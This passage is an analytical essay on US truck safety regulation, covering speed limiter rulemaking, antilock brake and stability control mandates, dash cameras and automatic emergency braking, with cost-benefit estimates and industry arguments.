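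I would put more weight on slower trucks having milder crashes than on any of these estimates of how many crashes limiters prevent.

### Nineteen years of rulemaking

ATA asked the regulators in 2006 to cap new heavy trucks at 68 mph and to stop owners from raising the setting. Road Safe America, a safety group, filed a similar petition with nine carriers, including Schneider and J.B. Hunt. ATA argued that speed was a bigger factor in truck crashes than the problems the government spent most of its safety budget on. It also expected savings on fuel, crashes and wear to offset the longer trips.

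NHTSA and FMCSA responded with a proposal in 2016. NHTSA would have required truck makers to set a limit, and FMCSA would have required carriers to keep it. The agencies did not choose a speed, but estimated the effects of three, in 2013 dollars:

| Top speed | Lives saved a year | Yearly cost of slower trips | Yearly net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162 to 498 | $1.56 billion | $1.1 to $5.0 billion |
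| 65 mph | 63 to 214 | $523 million | $1.0 to $2.8 billion |
| 68 mph | 27 to 96 | $209 million | $0.5 to $1.3 billion |

These estimates count only crashes that limiters would make less severe, not crashes they would prevent or cause. The agencies had less confidence in the figures for 60 mph.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) called the proposal a "dangerous mandate", Lockridge reported. Its main safety argument is that trucks moving slower than the cars around them cause crashes, because drivers behind them brake, change lanes and lose patience. It also says truckers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger.

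Research on speed differences is mixed. NHTSA and FMCSA cite studies from Virginia and Idaho that found no consistent safety effect when trucks had a lower speed limit than cars. Other studies found that vehicles travelling far from the average speed had a higher crash risk. Limiting all trucks' speeds would also make them more alike, which should reduce overtaking between trucks. The comparison by Hanowski and colleagues can't settle the question, because its relevant crashes excluded those in which another vehicle ran into the back of a truck, which is the kind OOIDA fears.

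OOIDA also accused the large carriers of wanting to handicap their competitors. Carriers that limit their trucks' speed have to compete for drivers with independent operators that don't, and a mandate would remove that disadvantage. The accusation is plausible, because the agencies expected large carriers to take some freight from small ones under the rule. But the large carriers' motives don't affect whether the rule would save lives, and OOIDA's members also had money at stake.

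FMCSA revived the idea in 2022 with a notice about trucks that already had suitable engine computers. More than 15,000 of the 15,638 comments opposed it, and about 300 offered some support. In July 2025, FMCSA and NHTSA abandoned both efforts in *Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025). They said automatic braking might prevent some of the same crashes, they couldn't tell whether limiters would cause more crashes than they prevented, and a federal cap would undercut states that allow trucks to go faster. They also said owner-operators would probably lose profit.

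The number of crashes was uncertain, but no more so than in 2016, when the agencies thought the rule worthwhile. By 2025 ATA had also changed its position, and favoured a limit of 70 mph for trucks with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control.

### Ontario's mandate

Ontario and Quebec made limiters compulsory in 2009, with a maximum of 105 km/h (about 65 mph). Hanowski and colleagues summarise several studies that the Canadian government had commissioned beforehand. One simulated a busy Toronto highway and found that limiters improved a measure of safety by 16% on average, with gains in 21 of 30 runs. In heavier traffic near ramps, with more than 1,250 vehicles an hour in each lane, trucks with limiters got in the way of merging cars and safety fell. Another study predicted that a national mandate would save 228 million litres of diesel a year, 1.4% of what Canadian road vehicles used.

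These were forecasts, so we can't tell from them whether Ontario's roads became safer. In Britain, the crash involvement rate of heavy trucks with speed limiters fell by 26% between 1993, when limiters became compulsory, and 2005. British officials thought limiters had played a significant part, but other things also changed over that period. In their 2025 notice, FMCSA and NHTSA dismissed foreign before-and-after comparisons for this reason, and because drivers and trucks differ between countries.

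### Dash cameras

A forward-facing camera can pay for itself without preventing a single crash. Suppose a camera costs $300 a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that its footage clears the driver in a dispute that would otherwise cost the carrier $20,000. The camera is worth $400 a year, so the carrier should buy it. The carrier in the earlier example did not install a device that was also worth $400, because it cost $1,000.

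An insurance discount makes the camera more attractive. ATRI puts premiums at 10.6 cents a mile, or about $9,100 a year for the average truck, so a 5% discount would save $456 a year. Large fleets, which face bigger claims, have more to gain from using the footage in court.

Cameras have spread quickly, rising from eighth place among safety technologies in the 2022 trade-magazine survey to third in 2024, according to Lockridge. This growth is weak evidence of fewer crashes, because a camera prevents a crash only if it changes how someone drives. That might happen if a manager reviews the footage and coaches the driver, or if drivers take more care when they know the camera is running.

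A camera facing the driver should be more useful for coaching, since it can show a driver looking at a phone. But a long-haul driver may eat and sleep in the cab, and many drivers consider constant filming there an invasion of privacy. A carrier that installs these cameras risks losing drivers, and a crash victim's lawyer could use the footage against the carrier. In the 2024 survey, 11% of fleets planned to add cameras facing both ways within a year, while 16% planned to add forward-facing ones.

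### Carriers choose the setting too

Carriers readily adopt profitable equipment, but they also choose its settings. Even a carrier that cares about safety has a financial reason to pick the most profitable speed. Lockridge reports that 41% of fleets with limiters in the 2024 survey set them between 68 and 70 mph, another 21% set them above 70, and only 23% set them at 65 or less. A 65 mph cap would save 36 to 118 more lives a year than a 68 mph cap, based on the regulators' 2016 estimates.

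Fleet data support lower limiter settings less strongly than the regulators' model does. Hanowski and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a carrier's setting and its rate of relevant crashes. But they had only 14 carriers with limiters, which did different kinds of work and mostly chose similar speeds, so they could easily have missed an effect.

The carrier's best speed setting can differ from society's, as the truck in the fuel example shows. If an hour of the truck's time is worth $40 to the carrier, slowing from 70 to 65 mph costs $3,780 a year and saves $3,275. The carrier would lose $505 by slowing down, so it stays at 70. If the lower speed would also prevent $1,000 of expected harm to other people, slowing down would be worth $495 to society, and staying at 70 is underinvestment even though the truck has a working limiter.

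When FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew the proposal, they pointed out that carriers remain free to limit their own trucks and that many already do. Limiters will probably stay common, but that doesn't mean carriers will set them at the speed that is best for everyone. If diesel rose to $4 a gallon, the carrier in the example would gain $215 by slowing to 65 mph. If the price fell back to $3.24, it would return to 70 mph, even though that speed would be just as dangerous to the people in the car ahead.

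## Antilock brakes and stability control, required of truck makers

Antilock brakes keep a truck's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. A locked wheel slides instead of rolling, so it does little to keep the truck on course. The driver can't steer if the front wheels lock, and the tractor and trailer can fold together in a jackknife if the tractor's rear wheels lock. Sensors measure how fast each wheel is turning, and a computer briefly releases the brake on any wheel that is about to lock.

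NHTSA has twice made truck makers fit these brakes. The first attempt failed in court and the second is still in force.

### The 1970s standard

In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring heavy trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. The proposal didn't mention antilock brakes, but most makers saw no other way to comply. They also had to fit much stronger front brakes, because existing trucks took far longer to stop.

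Makers warned that antilock units were unreliable, and that a truck with strong front brakes and a failed unit could be more dangerous than an old truck. NHTSA still put the standard into force for trucks in March 1975, though it relaxed the required stopping distance several times, to 293 feet in 1976. PACCAR, ATA and a group representing truck-body builders sued.

In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Ely, 1978), a federal appeals court agreed that trucks needed better brakes but found that the new ones often didn't work. General Motors had checked some of its customers' trucks and found 59% of the antilock systems out of order. Consolidated Freightways, a large carrier, found faults on 65% of its trailers in one check and 48% in another. These checks covered few vehicles, but other evidence supported them. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without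 warning, and some drivers and fleet managers disconnected warning lights that wouldn't stop flashing. Greyhound disconnected the antilock system on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

NHTSA had little evidence on the other side. It had tested three tractor-trailers built to the standard, and otherwise relied on some manufacturers' testimony and the lack of reported crashes caused by antilock brakes. It admitted it had done no compliance testing in the standard's first year. The court held that a regulator must make reasonably sure that its rules don't make the roads more dangerous, and that this standard was "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". It struck down the 60 mph stopping distances, so truck makers no longer needed antilock brakes until NHTSA had convincing evidence that they worked in everyday use. Other parts of the standard survived, as Levin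 (1978) explained to a trailer maker in *FMVSS Interpretation*.

In NHTSA's defence, many of the faults appeared only once makers began mass production, which might not have happened without a mandate. But NHTSA could have put a few hundred trucks into ordinary service first, as it later did.

Truck buyers paid for the antilock brakes, which witnesses told NHTSA added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of each vehicle. In 1979 a truck owner asked through a US senator whether the government would refund part of the cost, according to NHTSA's reply.

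### The 1995 rule

After the ruling, the American market for antilock truck brakes almost disappeared. One manufacturer's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). Few buyers wanted the brakes without a mandate, but this is poor evidence of underinvestment, because the brakes failed so often that carriers had good reason to avoid them.

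Development continued in Europe, which began requiring antilock brakes on new heavy truck models in 1991. From 1989 to 1991, NHTSA ran 200 tractors with antilock brakes in ordinary American fleets. Nineteen antilock components failed, so at most 19 tractors, or under 10%, had a failure in two years. That is far better than in the 1970s, when checks found about half the systems out of order when they were inspected.

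Congress told the Department of Transportation in 1991 to look at better truck brakes, and in 1995 NHTSA issued a rule that explicitly required antilock brakes and a warning light in the cab. Tractors also had to pass a braking test on a slippery curve. The rule applied to tractors built from March 1997 and to trailers with air brakes a year later.

The new rule also reduced the harm a faulty unit could do. Makers no longer needed unusually strong front brakes, so a truck whose antilock system failed would brake much like an older truck. In the 1970s, a failure could have left the truck worse than one without an antilock system.

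Opposition was milder this time. The truck makers' association "reluctantly" accepted the rule, and ATA supported antilock brakes but wanted more time. Associations representing private fleets, small trailer makers and firms that finish partly built trucks opposed the rule, mainly because of its cost.

### What happened to crashes

Antilock brakes seem to have prevented some crashes, but fewer than NHTSA expected. In *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, Allen (2010) compared tractors built before and after the rule took effect. The records didn't show how far each truck had driven, so Allen compared the number of crashes that antilock brakes might prevent with the number they couldn't affect, such as those where the truck was hit from behind. For example, if older tractors had 1,000 of the first kind for every 1,000 of the second, and newer tractors had only 900,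 the brakes would appear to have prevented 10% of the first kind.

In data from seven states, the typical reduction was 13%. But newer trucks also do different work, since fleets may use them for long trips and later sell them to owner-operators who drive shorter routes. When Allen compared tractors of similar ages, the reduction fell to 6% of relevant crashes, or 3% of all crashes reported to police. In four of the seven states, the age-adjusted reduction was small enough to be due to chance. NHTSA's engineers had predicted 8.86% fewer crashes after reading reports on 177 crashes from a German study.

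Allen found no clear effect of antilock brakes on fatal crashes; the estimated 2% reduction was not statistically significant. Tractors with antilock brakes jackknifed much less but had more fatal crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The size of that increase is uncertain. The raw data showed 43%, which Allen considered questionable because the average across four types of road was only 9%.

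In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011), NHTSA refused a petition from William Trescott, who used the evaluation to argue for dropping the antilock requirement. According to NHTSA, the petition cited an 11% increase in fatal crashes on fast rural roads, but the same evaluation found a 23% decrease on slower roads. Newer trucks probably drove more on the fast rural roads, so I wouldn't conclude much from the 11% increase.

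Some older tractors also had antilock brakes, which would make the brakes' effect look smaller than it was. Allen guessed from repair bills that about 10% of the older tractors had them, but allowing for that would only change a 10% reduction to 11%. There was too little data to judge antilock brakes on trailers.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the brakes to stop a truck from rolling over or turning more or less than the driver intends. It estimates the truck's mass and how much sideways acceleration the truck can take before tipping. If the truck gets close to that limit in a bend, the system cuts engine power and applies the brakes. It also compares where the driver is steering with how the tractor is turning. If the tractor turns too little in a right-hand bend, the system brakes the right rear wheel to pull it back. If the tractor turns too sharply in the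 same bend, the system brakes the left front wheel.

ESC can't save a truck that enters a bend much too fast, and it may not help if the truck hits a kerb or the cargo shifts. ESC also needs working antilock brakes.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015) required electronic stability control (ESC) on new tractors and most large buses. The agency projected that without the rule, 33.9% of new tractors in 2018 would have had ESC, 21.3% would have had roll stability control instead, and 44.8% would have had neither. Roll stability control costs less than ESC and helps prevent rollovers, but does little about other losses of control.

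Large carriers had probably adopted the two systems more widely than other carriers. ATRI gathered data from carriers on 135,712 trucks, about 80% of which had one of the systems. NHTSA warned that these carriers might not be representative.

NHTSA first estimated that ESC would cost $1,160 per vehicle. After taking several systems apart and pricing the components, it lowered the estimate to $585 for a tractor, about 0.5% of the $110,000 price. Upgrading from roll stability control would cost $194. The agency expected these results each year, once trucks and buses throughout the fleet had the system:

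| | NHTSA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 1,424 to 1,759 |
| Injuries prevented | 505 to 649 |
| Deaths prevented | 40 to 49 |
| Cost of equipment | $45.6 million |
| Net benefit | $312 to $525 million |

These are forecasts, and the one for antilock brakes was too optimistic. But the benefits of stability control would exceed its costs even if it prevented only a quarter as many crashes as NHTSA expected.

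NHTSA expected each dollar spent on ESC to save 58 to 92 cents on things like medical care, legal costs, property damage and traffic delays. Even a carrier that kept all those savings would lose money on the equipment. Adding the value people place on avoiding death and injury raises the return to between $8 and $12.50, so most of the benefit isn't financial. Liability makes carriers pay for some of that harm, but a judgment-proof carrier can avoid paying for much of it. Owner-operators have a personal reason to want ESC, since they could be killed if their own truck rolls over.

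The American Trucking Associations supported a stability control mandate but preferred one that allowed the cheaper roll stability control. So did the carrier Schneider, which had concluded that electronic stability control added little. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that a tractor may pull many kinds of trailer during its life, and that its maker can't know in advance which loads it will carry. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that driver training, better road signs and traffic enforcement would cost less. NHTSA answered that opponents had offered no data to support this, and that it had no power over training or traffic laws.

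The rule covered ordinary three-axle tractors, about 85% of the market, from August 2017. Other tractors had four years from the rule's publication, because only two companies supplied the systems and makers needed time to fit them to less common designs. According to NHTSA (2017), the truck makers' association later petitioned for a wider lane in the test for long tractors. This was a much smaller complaint than the one that ended the 1970s standard.

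### Advantages of regulating the maker

Checking a few truck makers is much easier than checking hundreds of thousands of carriers. To test ESC, a driver takes a loaded tractor into a tight curve at 30 mph or more, and the system must slow it to 29 mph within three seconds and 28 mph within four. NHTSA put the cost at $13,400 per tractor tested, and the result can apply to thousands of similar trucks. A government review of safety practices covers only one carrier, and John Hill, who testified in favour of the mandate, said it costs about as much as an ESC system.

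A truck maker is also much less likely than a small carrier to be judgment-proof. If its trucks don't comply, it may have to recall them at its own expense, so it has a reason to get the equipment right even if its customers would never pay extra for it.

The rule also treats competing buyers alike. If a tractor lasts nine years, ESC costs $65 a year. A carrier that buys it voluntarily may not be able to recover the $65, because rivals without it can charge less. If every new tractor has ESC, carriers can pass more of the cost on to shippers, and no maker can win a sale by leaving it out.

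But $65 is about 3% of the $2,000 a truck makes in profit each year at a 1% margin, so fear of being undercut can't be the main reason carriers went without ESC. A more important advantage of the mandate is probably that it doesn't depend on whether each carrier would gain from the device, has heard of it or believes it works.

### What a maker's duty leaves undone

A rule for new trucks improves safety only as fast as carriers replace old ones. NHTSA estimated that a tractor lasts eight to ten years. If carriers replace a ninth of their tractors each year, half the fleet will comply after four and a half years. For electronic stability control, that would be early 2022, almost ten years after NHTSA proposed the rule, although some trucks already had it. Small carriers that buy used trucks tend to wait longest.

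NHTSA considered requiring ESC on existing trucks too, but decided that the costs and safety risks would outweigh the benefits. Bendix, one of the two suppliers, estimated that each installation would take 80 to 120 hours. At the $33.40 an hour that NHTSA assumed for a technician, labour alone would cost about $2,700 to $4,000, compared with $585 for the whole system on a new tractor.

A mandate can also lead carriers to keep old trucks longer, as OOIDA predicted, or to buy new ones just before the deadline. NHTSA expected the ESC rule to have a tiny effect on sales. The rule would raise the price of a tractor by about $304, or 0.28%, averaged across all tractors, including those that would have had ESC anyway. Truck costs were about 21% of carriers' operating costs, and a 1% rise in freight prices would cut demand for freight by about 1.17%. Multiplying these figures gives a fall in sales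 of about 0.07%, or 101 of the 150,000 tractors sold each year.

Carriers would also have little reason to buy early. A carrier that bought a $110,000 tractor a year early to avoid paying $585 would pay about $5,500 in extra interest at 5%. Carriers have more reason to buy early when a rule adds thousands of dollars to the price, or when they expect the new equipment to break down.

Some makers are small as well. Many specialised trucks start as a bare chassis, which another company turns into a dump truck or a cement mixer. In the 1978 case, NHTSA admitted that these companies couldn't afford to road-test their trucks, and the court told the agency to specify another way for them to comply. The 2015 rule left out trucks built as a single unit, because NHTSA had too little research on them.

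Regulators can also struggle to test what they want makers to provide. NHTSA couldn't develop a test for the most common way that heavy vehicles lose directional control, which is turning less than the driver intends. The rule therefore includes a test of ESC's ability to prevent rollovers, but for directional control it only requires makers to install a system with certain parts and abilities. Two systems could both comply even if one is much better at keeping a truck on course.

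The maker can't maintain the truck after selling it. Inspectors at weigh stations in four states found antilock faults on 4% of the tractors covered by the 1997 requirement, according to Allen. Fleet repair receipts showed about 21 antilock repairs per 100 tractors over roughly two years. Four percent is low, but some of those tractors would probably have lost the benefit of stability control too. An owner-operator who can't spare a day for repairs may keep driving with the warning light on.

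Regulators have therefore tried to place a duty on carriers too. When NHTSA issued the 1995 rule, the Federal Highway Administration proposed requiring carriers to keep their antilock brakes working. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) would have required makers to fit ESC to nearly all heavy vehicles and carriers to keep it switched on and maintained, but the proposal has stalled.

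## Automatic emergency braking in trucks and in cars

Nearly every new car sold in America has automatic emergency braking (AEB), although the federal rule requiring it has not yet taken effect. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to install it, and did. Truck makers made no such promise, and a truck rule that Congress ordered is three years overdue, but many of the heaviest new trucks now come with AEB.

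AEB adds sensors and software to brakes that the vehicle already has. A radar unit at the front sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Many systems also have a camera behind the windscreen to help identify what the radar has detected. A computer then calculates the time until a collision, which is two seconds for a truck travelling at 45 mph, 40 metres behind a stopped car. The system sounds a warning, applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

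AEB uses the hardware of electronic stability control (ESC) to apply the brakes automatically. NHTSA and FMCSA found no manufacturer that sold AEB on a heavy vehicle without ESC. The driver can override the system by accelerating, according to Dan Murray of ATRI in Transport Topics.

### The carmakers' pledge

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, brokered the 2016 pledge together with NHTSA. The 20 carmakers agreed to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to extend this to large pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), Stellantis was the last to meet the pledge, with the vehicles it built in the year to August 2026. Only five of the 20 companies sell vehicles in the heavier group.

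The pledge requires little braking. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car therefore passes even if it only slows from 25 mph to 15 before hitting the car ahead. That is still useful, because it removes 64% of the car's kinetic energy. But slowing a car by 10 mph before a crash at 62 mph would remove only 30%.

The federal standard for cars, which NHTSA completed in 2024, is much harder to meet. The car must avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give them until September 2031, and small carmakers until 2032. In its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA explains that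 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal.

A coalition of safety groups and insurers called the delay unnecessary in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It said that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the original deadline, because a car can have some form of AEB and still fail the rule's tests at 62 mph. The long lead time is a better argument, since carmakers knew in 2024 what the tests would require.

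Many current systems perform much better than the pledge required, so something else must have caused the additional improvement. IIHS gives some of the credit to its own published ratings, which have tested pedestrian detection since 2019 and have included faster tests, with a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, since 2024. IIHS has an interest in crediting its ratings, and the approaching federal standard is another possible cause.

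It is also unclear how much the pledge achieved. Signing was voluntary, so the carmakers that signed may have been planning to fit AEB anyway.

### Does AEB prevent truck crashes?

According to NHTSA and FMCSA, vehicles over 10,000 pounds rear-end other vehicles about 60,000 times a year in the United States, killing 388 people and injuring about 30,000. These heavy vehicles range from large delivery vans to tractor-trailers. In 53% of the crashes, the heavy vehicle was going no faster than 30 mph, but those crashes caused only about 1% of the deaths. The 17% of crashes at over 55 mph caused 89% of the deaths. A truck system that worked only at the speeds in the carmakers' pledge would therefore prevent many minor crashes but very few deaths.

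The most direct evidence on trucks comes from a 2020 study by Eric Teoh of IIHS, who used crash rates and on-board video from fleets of the heaviest trucks. The results suggested that collision warning and AEB could prevent more than two in five crashes in which a large truck rear-ends another vehicle. In the crashes that still happened, trucks slowed by more than half on average between the system's intervention and the impact. Halving a truck's speed removes three quarters of its kinetic energy. But the sample had few severe crashes, and the fleets may not have been typical, so NHTSA and FMCSA did not use the results in their estimates.

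Researchers at Virginia Tech followed 150 tractor-trailers with AEB for a year and more than three million miles. They examined a sample of 6,000 alerts and interventions, including 264 in which AEB applied the brakes. In 84% of those 264, the driver had already reacted before the alert, and in another 13% the driver responded to it. The driver did nothing in the remaining 3%, or about eight cases, so AEB mostly backed up drivers who were already responding. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many crashes the system prevented.

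Both studies also depend on how good AEB was at the time. Early truck systems could brake at no more than 0.35 g, about a third of the force of gravity, and they ignored any vehicle that was already stationary when it came into radar range. A truck travelling at 45 mph needs 58 metres to stop at 0.35 g, compared with 34 metres at 0.6 g. The University of Michigan, working with the AEB supplier WABCO, estimated in a 2012 simulation that the early systems would cut deaths in the relevant tractor-trailer crashes by 24%. Systems that braked harder and also reacted to stationary vehicles would cut them by 44%, and an even more aggressive version by 57%.

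Trucks have since acquired those abilities. NHTSA tested a 2021 Freightliner Cascadia, a common long-distance tractor, by driving it toward a stationary dummy car. The truck stopped in time in nearly every run between 25 and 53 mph. It hit the dummy car at 56 and 59 mph and, more surprisingly, at four speeds between 12 and 22 mph. A smaller truck, a Ram 5500, stopped reliably up to 25 mph but hit the dummy car in two of five runs at 31 mph. None of the vehicles NHTSA tested avoided a collision at every test speed.

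### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023 NHTSA and FMCSA proposed requiring AEB on nearly all new heavy vehicles, and ESC on the smaller ones that didn't already need it. These are the effects they expected each year, once every vehicle covered by the rule had the equipment:

| | Over 26,000 pounds | 10,001 to 26,000 pounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 5,691 | 13,427 | 19,118 |
| Deaths avoided | 40 | 115 | 155 |
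| Injuries avoided | 2,822 | 5,992 | 8,814 |
| Cost of equipment | $65 million | $288 million | $353 million |

The proposal's expected net benefit was $1.8 to $2.6 billion a year. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) accounts for 106 of the 155 deaths avoided, and electronic stability control (ESC) for the other 49. AEB alone would cost $396 per vehicle. Adding both systems to a smaller truck would cost $716 to $1,083, so the lack of an earlier ESC rule for these trucks roughly doubles or triples the price of giving them AEB. (One passage of the proposal swaps the costs for the heavier and smaller vehicles, but the heavier group's cost is $65 million, because it has 164,405 vehicles at $396 each.)

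The estimates of crashes avoided are rough. The agencies based them on track tests of four vehicles. If a vehicle stopped in time in four runs out of five, they counted its AEB as 80% effective against that kind of crash. For the heavier vehicles, the results averaged 38.5% against stopped traffic and 49.2% against slower or braking traffic. The agencies then applied the same percentages to fatal and minor crashes, although most deaths happen at speeds where AEB is less reliable. But they counted no benefit from crashes that AEB would make less severe.

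The 2023 proposal's estimate that AEB would prevent 8,058 injuries also looks high compared with an older NHTSA study. Using crashes from 2010 to 2012, that study estimated that the rear-end crashes AEB could address injured 7,703 people a year, and it treated this as an upper limit on the benefit. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because they use different years and the older study deliberately excluded many kinds of crash.

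The agencies valued the benefits for the heavier vehicles at $662 to $875 million a year, compared with the $65 million for equipment. Even if the true benefits were only a fifth as large, they would still exceed the cost.

These numbers also bear on whether AEB would save the carrier money. The agencies assume that each year's new vehicles will avoid as many crashes over their working lives as the table shows for one year. AEB would therefore prevent one crash for every 29 of the heavier vehicles, and one death for every 4,100. At $396 a vehicle, preventing a crash costs about $11,400. If the average crash of this kind costs the carrier and its insurer more than that, AEB saves them money, even if they never pay for the worst crashes in full. That seems plausible, since about half of these collisions injure someone. On these assumptions, AEB is closer to a dashboard camera than to the hypothetical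 $1,000 device that a judgment-proof carrier had no reason to buy.

But the $396 figure is based on mass production, and a carrier that orders AEB as an option may pay much more. At $2,500, preventing a crash would cost about $72,000, and fewer carriers would gain. For a carrier with a single truck, AEB has only about a 3% chance of ever preventing a crash, so the carrier would probably see no return unless its insurer cut the premium in advance.

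### Braking for no reason

Many drivers hate AEB. In Transport Topics, Murray called it the "most despised or abhorred technology" among truck drivers, and attributed this to a belief that the truck takes over. Drivers also complain that the system sometimes brakes hard when nothing is in the way.

Schremmer (2023), in *AEB mandate would 'jeopardize' truckers' safety, OOIDA says*, reported that OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, made this its main objection to the 2023 proposal. The agencies received nearly 1,100 comments, many from drivers with bad experiences of AEB. One driver's truck had braked while passing another vehicle on a curve, and another time because a vehicle that had already moved onto an exit ramp was slowing down. Other drivers said shadows under bridges had triggered the brakes. An 80,000-pound truck that stops suddenly in a traffic lane endangers whoever is behind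 it.

NHTSA was already investigating 18 complaints of false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks, some of which had come to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation could affect as many as 250,000 trucks. That is about one complaint for every 14,000 trucks, and NHTSA reported no crashes. But drivers probably don't report most false alarms to a federal agency, so the true rate could be far higher.

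NHTSA and FMCSA replied that every system would have to pass two tests without braking. In one, the truck drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Neither test includes a curve, an exit ramp or a bridge, the situations that drivers described. The agencies admitted that the tests were not comprehensive and that they couldn't estimate the harm from false braking.

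A rough calculation shows how often false braking would have to cause a crash to cancel the benefit. If makers sell about 164,000 of the heavier vehicles a year and each lasts ten years, about 1.6 million will eventually have AEB. Suppose each one brakes hard for no reason once a year. AEB would then cause as many crashes as it prevents if one in 290 of these incidents led to a crash. That seems unlikely on an empty road but less so in heavy traffic. OOIDA is right that the agencies should have better data on this before they require the equipment, especially after a court struck down the 1970s brake standard for lack of such evidence.

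OOIDA also complained that the agencies hadn't properly consulted drivers, even though Congress had required it. The agencies pointed to an earlier study of 18 drivers who used a prototype warning system, FMCSA's education programme, and a field study still under way. In early results from the field study, about half of the drivers agreed at least slightly that AEB helps to avoid crashes.

OOIDA wanted more tests, and it wanted makers to prove that they had designed their systems to avoid false braking. Those demands would make the rule stricter for truck makers, so they aren't simply an attempt to block it. The American Trucking Associations, which speaks mainly for larger carriers, welcomed the proposal and said it had long supported AEB on all new vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Feds Move to Require AEBs for Heavy Trucks*.

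### Eleven years without a truck rule

Four safety groups petitioned NHTSA to require AEB on trucks, and the agency agreed in October 2015 to start work on a rule. In November 2021, Congress required a rule within two years, at least for the tractors and large buses that already had to have ESC. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration published a proposed rule four months before the deadline but did not issue a final rule in time.

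The agencies next planned to publish a revised proposal by the end of July 2026, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* (2026). By early December it had apparently not appeared. The agencies would need to take another round of comments on a revised proposal before they could issue a final rule.

The next version may also require less of truck makers. According to the law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the government now classes its AEB rules as "Deregulatory". Opponents challenged the car standard in court, and the November proposal would delay its tests and make them easier, according to Sidley.

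The missed deadline has not yet put any non-compliant trucks on the road, because even if the agencies had finished on time, the proposed schedule would have applied to new tractors from September 2027 and to most other heavy vehicles a year later. If they finish in November 2027 instead, the same schedule would start in September 2031. By the agencies' estimate, four years of new vehicles without the rule would lead to about 620 avoidable deaths over those vehicles' lives. The actual number would be smaller if makers keep adding AEB voluntarily.

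The European Union has required AEB on most new heavy trucks for about a decade, and NHTSA borrowed its parked-car test from the European rules. Daimler, which owns Freightliner and Western Star, and Volvo, which owns Mack, also sell trucks in Europe, so the companies behind several American brands have long built trucks under a mandate. The EU has kept its requirement, which is some evidence that false braking is tolerable. Europe's experience is a poorer guide to how many crashes an American rule would prevent, because roads, speeds and trucks differ.

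### Why cars got AEB first

The gap between cars and trucks has narrowed. In 2013, only 8% to 10% of the heaviest American trucks (those over 33,000 pounds, which include most long-distance tractors) had AEB. Volvo made it standard on all its tractors in 2017, and Peterbilt did the same for one of its main models in 2019. NHTSA and FMCSA cite market data showing that the large majority of the heaviest trucks sold between 2018 and mid-2022 had AEB as standard, including all ten best-selling models.

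Estimates of how many truck buyers choose automatic emergency braking (AEB) vary widely. Kenworth told Transport Topics that more than 70% of its main highway tractors have some form of collision mitigation. In the same article, a manager at the supplier ZF said that only 10% to 15% of buyers choose AEB and similar systems. The ZF figure may cover more kinds of truck, or more kinds of equipment. Murray said that neither the industry nor the government knows how widely the systems have been adopted.

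Smaller trucks are further behind. AEB is available on nearly all models between 10,001 and 16,000 pounds, but the agencies had no data on how many buyers choose it. Few trucks between 16,001 and 26,000 pounds have it. An explanation of why trucks are behind cars should also explain why the heaviest trucks are so far ahead of medium-sized ones.

The number of makers explains part of this. Getting a promise from 20 carmakers is easier than getting one from thousands of buyers. But a few groups also build most of the heaviest trucks, so a similar pledge would have been practical for tractors. Medium-sized trucks are harder, because about 570 small firms add bodies to chassis that larger companies build. A body that changes the truck's weight and balance can affect how its ESC should work, and equipment on the front, such as an auger, may take up the space for the AEB sensors.

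Car buyers also have more reason than carriers do to want AEB, because it protects them and their passengers. In fatal crashes between a large truck and a car, 97% of the deaths are in the car. Carriers buy AEB mainly to protect other people and avoid lawsuits. But the heaviest trucks, which are the most dangerous to others, got AEB before medium-sized ones, so protecting the buyer from injury can't be essential to adoption.

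Fear of lawsuits may have taken its place. A manager at Paccar's leasing company told Transport Topics that corporate lawyers were urging fleets to consider safety technology as protection against enormous jury awards. Large fleets buy many of the new tractors and have the most to lose in court. If truck makers choose standard equipment to suit these customers, small carriers eventually get AEB too, even if they would not have ordered it.

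Making AEB standard seems to increase adoption, but the size of the effect is unclear. Most buyers keep AEB when truck makers include it, but they may do so because removing it takes effort or because they wanted it anyway. Makers are also more likely to make a feature standard if their customers already like it. A better test would compare models for which a maker changed the default with similar models for which it did not.

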